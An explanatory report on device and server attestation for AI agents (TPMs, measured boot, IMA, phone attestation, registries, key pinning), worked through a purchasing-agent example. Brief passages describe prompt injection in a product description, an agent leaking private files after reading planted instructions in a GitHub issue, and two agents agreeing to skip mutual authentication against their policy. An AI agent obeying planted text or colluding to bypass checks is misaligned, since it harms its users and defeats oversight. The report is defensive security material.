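# Device and server attestation for AI agents

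## What does attestation prove about an AI agent, and to whom?

Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in a computer's hardware, of what the machine is and what software it has loaded. Another machine can check the signature remotely and use the statement to decide whether to grant access or share data. For example, an office network can admit only laptops that run approved, up-to-date software. A newer use of attestation is for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. These agents now log in to services, read private files and spend money without anyone watching each step.

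Device attestation lets a service check the laptop or phone an agent runs on. Server attestation lets the agent or its user check the remote machine that serves a model, another agent or a tool.

Suppose an employee runs a purchasing agent on a company laptop and asks it to reorder ball bearings. The agent program sends the request, along with price lists and past orders, to a language model in a cloud data centre. The model returns a proposed step, such as a stock query. The program sends the query to the supplier's server and passes the answer back to the model, and this repeats until the order goes through. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in general this way and treats an agent as a "workload", a running piece of software that needs an identifier and credentials like any other. By September 2026, a working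 group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft.

The people behind these three machines want to know different things about each other. The supplier wants to know whether a real customer will pay for the bearings, whether the order came from that customer's laptop, and whether the approved agent or a doctored copy sent it. The employee's company is about to send its prices and order history to a data centre it has never visited. It wants to know that the prompts reach the right provider, that the machine there runs the model the provider advertises, and that the staff cannot read what passes through. It also wants to know that the supplier's server really belongs to the supplier. The model provider needs at least to know which customer to bill.

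### Hashes, keys and protected hardware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a *measurement* is the hash of a program or configuration that a machine has loaded.

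A key pair consists of a private key *sk*, which its owner keeps, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. The owner uses *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) over a message *m*. Anyone with *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. A valid signature therefore identifies the key that made it, but doesn't show that *m* is true. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an agent can keep a signed log of everything it did, and the log will stay well-formed even after someone replaces the agent's model, because the altered software still has the key.

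A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. Someone must also vouch for the signer's key, so certificates form a chain. An issuing authority signs the supplier's certificate, a root authority signs the issuing authority's certificate, and the root's public key comes with the laptop's operating system. Attestation uses the same kind of chain, with the hardware manufacturer at the root. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the main specification for security chips, describes the basic case. A device has a unique key pair built in, and the vendor issues a certificate for it. The device signs claims about itself, and a verifier checks those claims against a policy. The verifier also needs some privilege to grant or withhold. The group notes that attestation doesn't improve security if the verifier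 only files the results in a log that nobody reads.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, uses certificates to authenticate the far end of a connection. During setup, the server signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, which shows the laptop that the server holds the key certified for the supplier's name. Usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client does too, which, as Kasselman and colleagues explain, gives the server cryptographic proof that the agent controls its private key. They also note that many networks place a proxy or load balancer in the path, which ends one TLS connection and opens another, and that the agent's identity does not automatically carry over to the new connection. Even over an unbroken connection, TLS authenticates only a name and a key, not the software that uses the key.

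Attestation requires something in the hardware to keep a record that the software cannot rewrite. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware component that holds keys, stores measurements as the machine starts up, and signs them on request. Other components take these measurements and send them to the TPM. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP allow a TEE to hold a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

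Laptops usually offer a TPM or something like it, and cloud servers can offer a TEE, a difference that matters for the example. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which describes a design not yet fully built, grades agents on a four-level assurance scale. Keys held in ordinary software score 0, and keys in an operating system's key store without hardware isolation score 1. A laptop with a TPM typically reaches 2, because the hardware protects the keys but the agent's code still shares the machine with everything else that runs on it. Level 3 requires a TEE that also isolates the agent's code and measures the program that runs it.

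### From nonce to verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's common vocabulary for attestation and defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The verifier uses information from two other parties. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches for the attestation key, which signs the evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

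When the purchasing agent wants to place its order, a typical exchange runs as follows.

1. The supplier's server asks its verifier for a nonce, a fresh random number, and passes it to the laptop.
2. The laptop's protected hardware signs the nonce and the recorded measurements together with its attestation key. This signed bundle is the evidence.
3. The laptop sends the evidence to the supplier's server, which forwards it to the verifier without needing to understand it.
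4. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the attestation key to the manufacturer, checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a plain pass or fail or a fuller description of the laptop, and returns it to the supplier's server.
6. The supplier's server applies the supplier's own policy. It may take the order, refuse it, or cap the amount.

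Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after the employer who calls a job applicant's old school. In their passport model, the laptop first sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can then show to any number of suppliers. The choice affects privacy because evidence can reveal exactly which firmware a machine runs, which helps an attacker target a laptop with a weak version. With a passport, the supplier doesn't need to see the raw evidence.

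The nonce stops an attacker from recording good evidence and presenting it again later. If the verifier sends the nonce at time *t*₁ and issues its result at *t*₂, it can require *t*₂ − *t*₁ to be below some threshold *T*, which ensures that the hardware signed within that window. The measurements may be much older. A laptop that starts at 8 a.m. and receives a nonce at 3 p.m. can sign within a second, but the values it signs describe the software that loaded at 8 a.m. If the verifier's policy accepts the laptop's own figure for the delay *d* between measuring and signing, the verifier can apply the stricter test (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *d* < *T*. Here *d* is seven hours, so the laptop fails for any threshold shorter than that. Even if a machine passes, its state can change immediately after it signs.

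### Three claims that a login can blur

When the supplier's server accepts a login from the agent, people can easily infer three separate claims, but different mechanisms support each one and none implies the others. The responsibility claim is that some person or company has authorised the agent and will answer for what it does. The identity claim, in the narrow technical sense, is that a particular machine or program, holding a particular key, is at the other end. The integrity claim is that the software loaded there is the expected software.

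Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four kinds of identity. A model is identified by its trained weights, an agent by its configuration of instructions and permitted tools, and a workload as one running process on one host, while a delegated identity traces authority back to a human or an organisation. The same agent configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sorts existing technologies along similar lines: certificates bind names to keys, OAuth authorises applications that act for a user, and TPMs and TEEs prove what code is running.

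The easier mismatch to see is a device that has integrity but lacks authority. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. Every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer may pass attestation, but the company wants to admit only the ones it owns. By the same reasoning, passing attestation does not entitle a stranger's laptop to order ball bearings on someone else's account.

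Attestation is interesting for agents because of the opposite mismatch, in which altered software presents valid credentials. This can happen with any of the credentials that agents commonly use.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. The service checks only that the sender has the key, so it cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program using the same key (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

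In one case from September 2025, a software package called postmark-mcp let AI agents send email and passed itself off as a product of the email service Postmark. Fifteen versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside server. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*. Postmark stressed that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service remained secure. The package could copy emails without breaching Postmark presumably because it logged in with each customer's own valid key. If so, Postmark had no reason to refuse the messages and no means of inspecting the software at fault.

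OAuth improves on the API key by letting a user grant an application limited rights for a limited time through a token. Suppose an employee signs in to a supplier's site on Monday and authorises an agent to place orders. On Tuesday a poisoned update changes the agent program so that it substitutes a different delivery address. The supplier's server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers orders. The token is still valid, so it passes these checks. Surapani and colleagues note that ordinary OAuth scopes, such as permission to send email, do not encode the task, the recipient or the limits on content. Some tokens work only together with a private key, which makes a copied token useless elsewhere. That would not help here, because the altered program runs on the same laptop and can use the key already there.

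A workload certificate is a short-lived certificate that a company's infrastructure issues to a running program. SPIFFE is the best-known standard for these certificates. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If somebody replaced the model's weights on the model provider's server in the purchasing example, the certificate would still name the right service, the private key would still match, and TLS would still connect.

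Sokolov built a small demonstration of how attestation would expose such a swap, using an emulated TPM in which one register held a stand-in for the model's measurement. When Sokolov changed that value, the signature on the evidence still verified, but the verifier flagged that the value no longer matched the reference. Evidence can therefore pass the signature check and fail the software check. When Sokolov replayed old evidence against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The demonstration shows only that the logic works, because an emulated TPM cannot provide a hardware guarantee and Sokolov did not hash a real model.

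Workload-identity issuers do check a program before they certify it. Kasselman and colleagues describe checks that can include hardware evidence, software measurements or just a record of where the program is running. But their draft requires no particular check, so one valid certificate may rest on hardware evidence and another on little more than a platform's record that it started the program. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak and colleagues, 2026), a gap analysis by the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists the resulting gaps. Among them, a credential is only weakly tied to the running instance that received it, and the relying party cannot inspect what the workload consists of.

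One fix, proposed in *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026), is for the issuer to require attestation before giving a program an ordinary key, token or certificate. A supplier whose old order system cannot read attestation results would then see no change. But the supplier would depend on a check that someone else made earlier, and the credential would look the same as one issued without a check.

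### Who attests to whom

Attester, verifier and relying party are roles, and a machine can hold more than one, or different ones in different exchanges. When the agent places an order, the laptop is the attester and the supplier's server is the relying party. When the agent sends a prompt to the cloud, the model's server is the attester and the laptop is the relying party. The laptop can also act as its own verifier if it stores the manufacturer's root key and the reference values. It should usually also tie the evidence to the connection by accepting only a server that holds the attested key, which is the idea behind key pinning.

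The roles change again if the company moves the purchasing agent from the laptop to the data centre. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform for running agents this way. The user sends a nonce to the platform's attestation service, which returns a report on the platform, a separate report on the graphics processor that runs the model, a public key and a set of start-up measurements. After the agent finishes its job, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with existing ones of the models, data and agent policy in another report. The agent is now part of the attested server, so the employee is checking the agent itself, whereas the laptop was checking only the model behind it. The supplier may want evidence from the same cloud machine, which would then attest as a server to the employee and as a client to the supplier.

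If both ends require attestation, one has to attest first. Birkholz and colleagues point out that evidence can contain sensitive details, so an attester may reasonably require the verifier to attest before disclosing anything. To avoid a deadlock, they say, one side's evidence must be safe to share with a party that has not yet attested. In the purchasing example, the cloud server seems the natural choice to go first, since its evidence describes a service that the provider already offers to the public, whereas the laptop's evidence describes one employee's machine.

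The language model should also not decide the order of these checks. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy. They conclude that ordinary, deterministic code outside the model must enforce such checks.

### What could go wrong

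Ganesan lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved the credentials of agents or software developers. In one, malicious versions of a developer tool called Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using AI tools already on those machines to find them. In another, an attacker planted instructions in a public bug report on GitHub. An agent that read them opened private files and published their contents, using a single token that covered every repository its user could access.

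Attackers could come at the purchasing agent from several sides, and the table sets out eight ways.

| Threat | What the attacker does in the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| Copied credential | Takes the agent's key or token from the laptop and places orders from another machine |
| Altered client | Changes the agent program on the laptop and leaves its credentials in place |
| Impostor server | Gets the agent to connect to a machine that poses as the supplier or the model provider |
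| Swapped model | Runs a different model behind the provider's genuine address |
| Relayed evidence | Answers the supplier's nonce with genuine evidence from someone else's healthy laptop |
| Compromised device | Gains administrator rights on the laptop and works through the approved agent |
| Hostile operator | Controls the data centre's machines and tries to read prompts or fake the server's evidence |
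| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in a product description that the agent will read |

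## How does a device prove what it is running?

Evidence from the employee's laptop is useful to the supplier only if the signing key is in a real security chip and the signed values describe the software on that same laptop. The verifier checks the key once, when the laptop enrols, while the laptop records its software every time it starts.

### Two keys in one chip

A TPM contains an endorsement key, a key pair unique to that chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key, and the private key stays inside the chip. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the endorsement key and its certificate establish that the chip is genuine, while a separate attestation key signs the evidence. The endorsement key normally only decrypts, so it can't sign the evidence itself.

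The manufacturer has never seen the attestation key, so the verifier has to find out whether it sits in the same chip as the endorsement key. A signature from the attestation key can't settle this, because malware could generate an ordinary key in software, call it an attestation key and sign whatever the verifier asks. Verifiers therefore use a challenge that only the right chip can answer. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, a proposal to register AI agents by their hardware, described the procedure in its May version. In outline:

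1. The laptop sends the endorsement key's certificate, the attestation key's public half and a technical description of the attestation key, which states, for instance, that the key cannot leave the chip.
2. The verifier follows the certificate chain to a manufacturer it accepts.
3. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key, together with a hash of the attestation key's description.
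4. The TPM decrypts the challenge, but releases the secret only if it holds a key whose description has that hash.
5. The laptop returns the secret, and the verifier issues a certificate for the attestation key.

From then on, the verifier can accept the attestation key's signature without repeating the challenge. The description also marks the key as "restricted", so the TPM will not use it to sign outside data made to look like one of the TPM's own reports. Malware on the laptop therefore can't forge a list of healthy measurements and have the TPM sign it.

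### Measuring the start-up sequence

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before handing over control, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which TPM 2.0 defines 24.

Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* the register with a new measurement:

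PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order. The registers that record start-up reset only when the machine restarts.

Real registers usually hold 32-byte SHA-256 values, but a toy hash on two-digit numbers shows the arithmetic. Let H(p || m) be the last two digits of 7*p* + *m*, and let the register start at 0. On the altered laptop, an attacker has replaced the boot loader, which changes the boot loader's measurement from 45 to 46.

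| Component | Approved laptop: measurement | Register after it | Altered laptop: measurement | Register after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Kernel | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

Both laptops load the same kernel, but the registers end at 33 and 40. The altered boot loader can't remove its own measurement, 46, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. The boot loader could load a doctored kernel and report the approved kernel's measurement, but the register would still end at 40. In the toy version, the attacker can avoid this by reporting 23 for the kernel, since 7 × 30 + 23 = 233 and the register ends at 33. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

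No earlier software measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to trust the laptop's manufacturer to have protected it.

A TPM's evidence, known as a quote, is a signature over the verifier's nonce *n* and a hash of the selected registers:

quote = Sign(*sk*_AK, *n* || H(PCR_0 || PCR_1 || …))

where *sk*_AK is the private half of the attestation key. With the quote, the laptop sends a log of the individual measurements. Anyone who controls the laptop can edit this log, but the verifier replays it through the extend formula and requires the outcome to match the signed registers. An honest log from the altered laptop reads 12, 46, 30. It replays to 40 and matches the quote, but the verifier then fails to find 46 among its reference values. If malware changes the 46 to 45, the log replays to 33 and no longer matches.

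A TPM can also enforce a check locally. Sasaki and colleagues describe *sealing*, in which the chip releases a secret only when chosen registers hold the expected values. If the company seals the purchasing agent's credentials this way, a laptop with an altered boot loader can't unlock them.

The cryptography is easier to get right than the list of reference values. Each firmware or kernel update produces new measurements, which must be added to the verifier's list before they appear in a quote. A company that manages its own laptops can maintain this list, but a ball-bearing supplier can hardly track the approved firmware of every customer's laptops. The passport model, in which the customer's own verifier checks the measurements, is therefore more plausible here. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay,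 2024) sets out the IETF's existing workflow for TPM checks, but it is an informational document written for network equipment rather than employees' laptops.

### Files that load after start-up

The quote so far covers everything up to the kernel, but not the purchasing agent, which the employee opens hours later. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) adds files to the record. Under the administrator's policy, the kernel hashes a program or library before it runs, adds the hash and the file's name to a list, and extends a TPM register with the new entry. The verifier replays this list against a signed quote, as it does with the start-up log.

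If a poisoned update changes the agent program, the kernel records a hash that the verifier has never approved the next time the program starts, and the laptop fails attestation. A legitimate update that the company forgot to list causes the same failure. Automatically approving each new release from the agent's publisher is a worse mistake, because the company will then approve a poisoned release too. Users of the postmark-mcp package received the harmful line of code in an ordinary release, which IMA would have recorded accurately.

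Keylime, an open-source project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, uses these measurements to check machines continuously. A small program on each machine collects the IMA list and requests TPM quotes. A registrar first checks that the endorsement and attestation keys belong to the same chip. A verifier then repeatedly evaluates new evidence from the machine and sends a revocation notice if the machine no longer passes. In the purchasing example, the company could withdraw the agent's token when it receives a notice, so the laptop would lose access during the day rather than at its next restart.

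Continuous checks can also raise false alarms at any time. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and others, who found that unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail and identified five ways to evade IMA's measurements. Generating the verifier's policy automatically reduces these problems, but the machine must still stay connected to a verifier that keeps checking it.

IMA can show that the approved agent program ran on the laptop, but not that this program sent a particular order. Sasaki and colleagues address a version of this problem for applications that call code inside a TEE. In their system, a separate measuring program hashes the application's code each time the application makes such a call, and the protected code proceeds only if a remote verifier accepts the result. SELinux, an access-control system in Linux, lets only the measuring program use the TPM's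 quoting functions. Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated prover and built a prototype on Intel SGX. Their guarantees assume that an attacker cannot modify the kernel after start-up, but an attacker with full control of a laptop may be able to do so.

### Phones

If the employee runs the purchasing agent on a phone instead, the supplier receives the narrower statements that phone makers offer, mainly about one key and one app, rather than a log of measurements.

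With Android Key Attestation, an app can ask the phone's hardware to generate a key and pass along a challenge from the service. The hardware returns a certificate chain for the new key that ends at Google's attestation root. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes two hardware security levels. A StrongBox key sits in a separate tamper-resistant chip, and a "trusted environment" key sits in a TEE, which offers weaker isolation. The certificate also shows whether the phone started with a verified operating system, so a service can reject phones whose owners have unlocked the boot loader. Services also have to check Google's list of revoked attestation keys, because attackers sometimes extract keys from phones.

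In Google's Play Integrity, the service chooses a nonce, the app passes it to Google's interface, and Google returns a signed verdict on the device, the app and the user's account. In Apple's App Attest, the app generates a key in the Secure Enclave, Apple's isolated security processor, and obtains an attestation for it. The service checks the attestation once against Apple's root certificate, and the app then signs its requests with the same key. *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026) recommends single-use nonces for all such checks, with about five minutes as a reasonable upper limit on their lifetime.

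| Mechanism | What the signature covers | Who judges | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Key Attestation | The challenge, where the key lives, and how the phone started | The service, from facts in the certificate | Whether the app is unmodified |
| Play Integrity | The nonce, with conclusions about the device, app and account | Google, and then the service decides what to do | Whether a given signing key sits in hardware, unless the service checks that separately |
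| App Attest | The nonce, a Secure Enclave key, and the published app on a genuine Apple device | Apple certifies, and the service checks the certificate and its own nonce | What the approved app does after it has enrolled |

Google and Apple can judge whether an app is genuine because they run the stores that distribute it, so in effect they already hold the reference values. No single company is in that position for laptop software, which is one reason app checks are routine on phones and rare on laptops.

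### Tying the key to an agent

A protected key can't by itself be matched to the agent it belongs to. Three designs from 2026 link keys to agents, but none of them is a standard.

Hardt's bootstrap guidance covers how an agent first obtains its identity. An agent provider, typically the publisher of the agent app, issues short-lived agent tokens. On a phone, the procedure runs roughly like this:

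1. The employee signs in, and the app generates a *durable key* in the Secure Enclave or StrongBox.
2. The provider sends a nonce, and the app obtains an App Attest or Play Integrity result that includes it.
3. The provider checks the result and records the employee's account, the durable key and the attestation together.
4. For each new token, the app generates a temporary key in ordinary memory. The durable key signs a statement that names the temporary key, and the provider issues a token for it.
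5. The agent signs its requests to other services with the temporary key, and replaces it when the token runs out.

A stolen temporary key works only until the token expires, typically after an hour. The durable key signs only renewals, so an attacker has fewer chances to misuse it. But renewal usually doesn't repeat the attestation. Hardt suggests that providers who want periodic checks might repeat it every 30 days, for example. A supplier could then receive a token issued minutes ago but based on a four-week-old check of the phone. The signature would show that the same key is still in use, but not what had happened to the phone since that check.

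Hardt's plans for attestation became much less strict between April and May. The April version of Hardt's *AAuth Bootstrap* proposed a standard that required web and mobile agents to pass a platform check whenever they obtained a token, except that mobile agents could renew one with just a signature from the durable key. In the May version, which is informational guidance, Hardt makes attestation optional and expects most consumer services to do without it. That version was due to expire on 7 November 2026. The main specification, Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026), was still an individual draft at its September revision, meaning no IETF working group had adopted it.

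Neither version fully covers the purchasing agent on its company laptop. The May text marks desktop apps as "TBD" and sketches where the keys would be stored. The April text left company-managed desktops for later, but suggested that the company's device-management system could attest both the laptop and the approved software. That would suit this example well, since the company already decides which software its laptops may run.

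Drake's registry, by contrast, uses hardware that laptops have. An agent enrols with an accredited registrar, which checks its TPM and asks a central registry whether the chip is already registered. The registry stores a hash of the chip's endorsement key and gives the agent a permanent identifier. The top two assurance tiers require a physical TPM or a physical security token such as a YubiKey. Secure enclaves and virtual TPMs rank below them, and ordinary software keys rank last. When the agent places an order, it presents a token containing its identifier and tier, and signs the request with the enrolled key.

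This token does not show what software the laptop is running. Drake states in the October revision that the identity does not imply anything about software condition, model or behaviour. The registry uses the chip to establish *which* agent is calling and never requests a quote of the registers, so a supplier cannot infer from "hardware-backed" that the software is unmodified.

The October revision is an individual draft with experimental status. Drake runs a registrar that offers a beta implementation, and also operates the only two services the draft lists as accepting its tokens, an email service and a chat platform. These systems show that the pieces can work together, but not yet that operators of independent services want to use them.

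Aegon records what AI agents do with licensed articles. After an Android agent reads an article, it signs a receipt with its StrongBox key, or with a TEE key on phones without StrongBox. The receipt names the transaction, a hash of the content and the licence terms. The broker, which is the company that issues the licences, checks the phone's certificate chain, security level and start-up state, verifies the signature, and compares the content hash with the publisher's. Offline phones can store receipts and send them in batches of up to 100, but the broker rejects any receipt more than seven days old.

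Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that Key Attestation doesn't prove that the app is unmodified. A modified app on an otherwise uncompromised phone could therefore sign a receipt for temporary use and keep a permanent copy of the article. They plan to add Play Integrity to close this gap. Aegon is still a design with planned experiments, and figures such as a signing time below 100 milliseconds are targets.

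### Which attacks fail, and on what conditions

Hardware-bound keys protect best against the use of copied credentials. The malicious Nx packages collected thousands of keys and tokens that worked from any computer. If the purchasing agent's token requires a signature from the laptop's TPM, a thief who copies every file on the laptop still can't place an order from another computer. The supplier has to verify that signature on every request, or at the start of every mutually authenticated connection. Drake warns that a service that checks only the token loses all the hardware's protection when the token is used. Malware on the laptop can also use the TPM to sign its own requests without obtaining the private key.

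A fraudster can run thousands of simulated phones on a server, but none of them has a key that Apple or Google has certified, so a service can reject them by requiring a hardware-backed result. According to Drake's October revision, some platforms offer no attestation to outside registrars, in which case a registrar may accept an enclave key on first use. An ordinary software key can produce the same exchange, so the registrar can't tell from the exchange whether the key is actually in an enclave. With virtual TPMs, whoever runs the virtual machines can create as many TPMs as they like.

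To catch an altered client, the verifier needs a recent measurement of the program itself, through IMA or the phone maker's app check. Someone also has to keep a correct list of approved versions to compare it with. If the verifier checks the laptop's own evidence, it also needs a way to tell that the evidence came from that laptop and not from another one running an approved version.

The fourth target is the Sybil attack, in which someone creates many fake identities cheaply. With software keys, one person can generate enough for a thousand fake customers in seconds. Under Drake's rule, every top-tier identity needs its own accepted chip or token. If the cheapest accepted device costs *c*, then *N* identities cost at least *N* × *c*. The buyer can't reuse the devices for a second batch because the registry never releases a device once it is registered.

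This arithmetic depends on counting chips correctly. Many TPMs carry certified endorsement keys for more than one algorithm, so a registrar that accepted any of them could give one chip several identities. In the October revision, the registrar has the TPM re-derive one specified RSA key from its built-in seed and compares the result with the manufacturer's certificate. To ensure that the chip itself replies, the registrar first encrypts a random value to the endorsement key. The registrar and the TPM derive a shared key from this value, and the TPM authenticates its answers with that key. Drake has measured this method only in a proof of concept on four TPMs, and the reference registrar still uses an older method.

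A dishonest registrar could get around all of this by inventing chip fingerprints and labeling software keys as top-tier hardware, and the central registry could not detect it. The supplier therefore has to trust the registrar's honesty as well as the chip. Drake's remedies are auditing registrars and withdrawing their accreditation.

The rule also restricts honest users. A laptop's TPM supports one top-tier identity, so a second agent on the same machine needs a separate physical token to get its own. If the company sells the laptop, the chip stays reserved, so the buyer can't enrol it at the top tier. If an agent's only device breaks, nobody can recover control of the agent's identity. This is deliberate, because an attacker could otherwise falsely claim to have lost a device.

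### Tracking, and who decides which devices count

A permanent identity makes fraud expensive, but it also makes the owner easy to track. Services that see the same identifier can compare records, and Drake describes the identifier as "intentionally a strong correlator" that may indirectly expose information about the person behind the agent. The registry keeps chip fingerprints out of public lookups, but this doesn't prevent tracking when every service sees the same identifier.

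This hardly matters for the purchasing agent, because the supplier already knows the company's account and delivery address. It matters much more for a personal agent that reads news, compares insurance and asks about medical symptoms for its owner.

Hardt instead gives each installation of an agent its own identifier. The identifier stays the same across the services that bind agents to people, so those services could still correlate the installation's activity. Reinstalling the app creates a new identity, which gives a fresh start to users and fraudsters alike, so these identities can't be scarce in the way Drake wants.

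One way to limit tracking is to give each site a different pseudonym. Aegon derives an identifier from the device key and the publisher's domain, so two publishers can't use it to match their records. But the broker verifies every receipt with the device's public key, so it can presumably link a phone's activity across all publishers.

Direct Anonymous Attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen devised in 2004, goes further. An issuer checks the TPM's endorsement key once and signs a credential for a secret number *f* inside the chip, without learning *f*. When the chip later signs evidence, it also proves that it holds a valid credential, but doesn't reveal which one. For a site with the name *b*, it can show the pseudonym

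*N* = H(*b*)^*f*

where H turns the name into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from *N*. The same chip always produces the same *N* for one site, so the supplier can recognise a returning laptop or limit each chip to one account. A different site sees a different value and can't connect the two, and neither can the issuer. Preventing mass sign-ups at one site therefore doesn't require a worldwide identifier.

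Per-site pseudonyms prevent services from sharing a device's history. If the purchasing agent cheats one supplier, that supplier can block its pseudonym but can't warn the others about the same chip. Drake calls for identities that carry their record from service to service, which per-site pseudonyms rule out by design. The evidence can also identify the laptop even if the signature doesn't. An IMA list with thousands of files may well be unique to one machine, which is another reason for the laptop to use the passport model.

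Anonymity doesn't address the other half of the objection, which is about the power of manufacturers. An anonymous credential still needs an issuer, and the issuer decides which chips qualify. Aegon's broker rejects any phone with an unlocked boot loader, even if the owner unlocked it to install a more secure operating system. In Drake's design, a governance authority keeps the list of accepted manufacturers. If the authority declares a manufacturer's existing evidence untrustworthy, the affected devices lose their tier until they requalify. Their identities still work at services that don't require a tier, and an agent that has also enrolled a device from another manufacturer can switch to that device.

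The drafts address this mainly by allowing alternatives. Attestation is optional in Hardt's guidance, and Drake's lowest tier accepts software keys. But neither draft can require suppliers to accept agents that use these options, and if most suppliers ask for the top tier, agents will have no real choice.

Hardt also describes self-hosted agents, whose owners publish the agent's public key on their own internet domain and need no approval from a manufacturer. In the ball-bearing example, the buyer's company could do this today by listing the keys of its own laptops. The supplier would accept the list because it already has a contract with the company. Anyone without a contract would learn only that the domain's owner vouches for the key, and would have to trust the owner's claim that the key is stored in a chip.

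## How does a client check a server and pin its key?

The purchasing agent deals with two servers, and key pinning is useful with both. The supplier runs an ordinary web server without attestation, so the laptop can check only its name and key. The model provider runs its model in a confidential virtual machine, so the laptop can also check the software that holds the key.

### Remembering the right key

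When the agent connects to the supplier, the laptop normally accepts any certificate chain that leads to a root in its operating system's list. Most authorities under those roots can issue a certificate for any name, so an impostor needs only one careless or hacked authority to get a valid certificate for the supplier's name. Google guarded against this by building the expected keys for its own sites into Chrome. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), those keys helped expose an attack on the authority DigiNotar in 2011 and a certificate that another authority, TURKTRUST, issued by mistake in 2012.

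A stored hash of an expected key is called a pin:

pin = SHA-256(*pk*)

Here *pk* is the server's public key with a label for its algorithm. On each connection, the client makes the usual certificate checks, hashes every public key in the chain, and continues only if at least one hash is on its stored list. It does this before sending any web request, so an impostor receives neither the order nor the agent's token. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) set out the internet standard for pinning in browsers (RFC 7469). It pinned keys rather than whole certificates so that a site could renew its certificate without changing the pin.

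If the supplier gives the company the hash when they sign a contract, the pin protects the agent starting with its first connection. The browser standard instead let a site send its pins during a visit, an approach known as trust on first use. An attacker who intercepts the first visit with a false certificate goes unnoticed and can pin the browser to their own key. To stay hidden, the attacker has to intercept every later visit too.

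Pins can make a client reject a legitimate server after its keys change. Suppose the supplier pins its current key A and a spare key B, which it keeps offline. The agent stores both pins on 15 January for 60 days, roughly the maximum that Evans and colleagues suggest. In February the supplier starts using B and announces a new spare, C. On 1 March it switches to C. An agent that connected in February has pinned C, but one that last connected on 15 January refuses to connect until its pins expire on 16 March. The standard made a backup pin compulsory because a site that pinned a single key and then lost it would lock out all its regular visitors. A site could also pin its certificate authority's key, which would let it change its own keys more freely, but clients would then accept any false certificate from that authority.

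Two years later, Palmer (2017), who co-wrote the standard, proposed removing it from Chrome in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*. Palmer explained that site operators struggled to choose keys that would work everywhere, because browsers trust different roots and authorities rearrange their certificate chains. A mistake could make a site unreachable. *Hostile pinning* could do the same: an attacker with a false certificate pins visitors to the attacker's key, which shuts them out of the real site. Palmer knew of no actual case. A crawl in August 2016 had found the standard in force on only 375 of the million most popular sites. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* gives much the same reasons for the eventual removal. Firefox also dropped the feature, and Edge and Safari never had it, according to the version tables in Can I use's *HTTP Public Key Pinning*.

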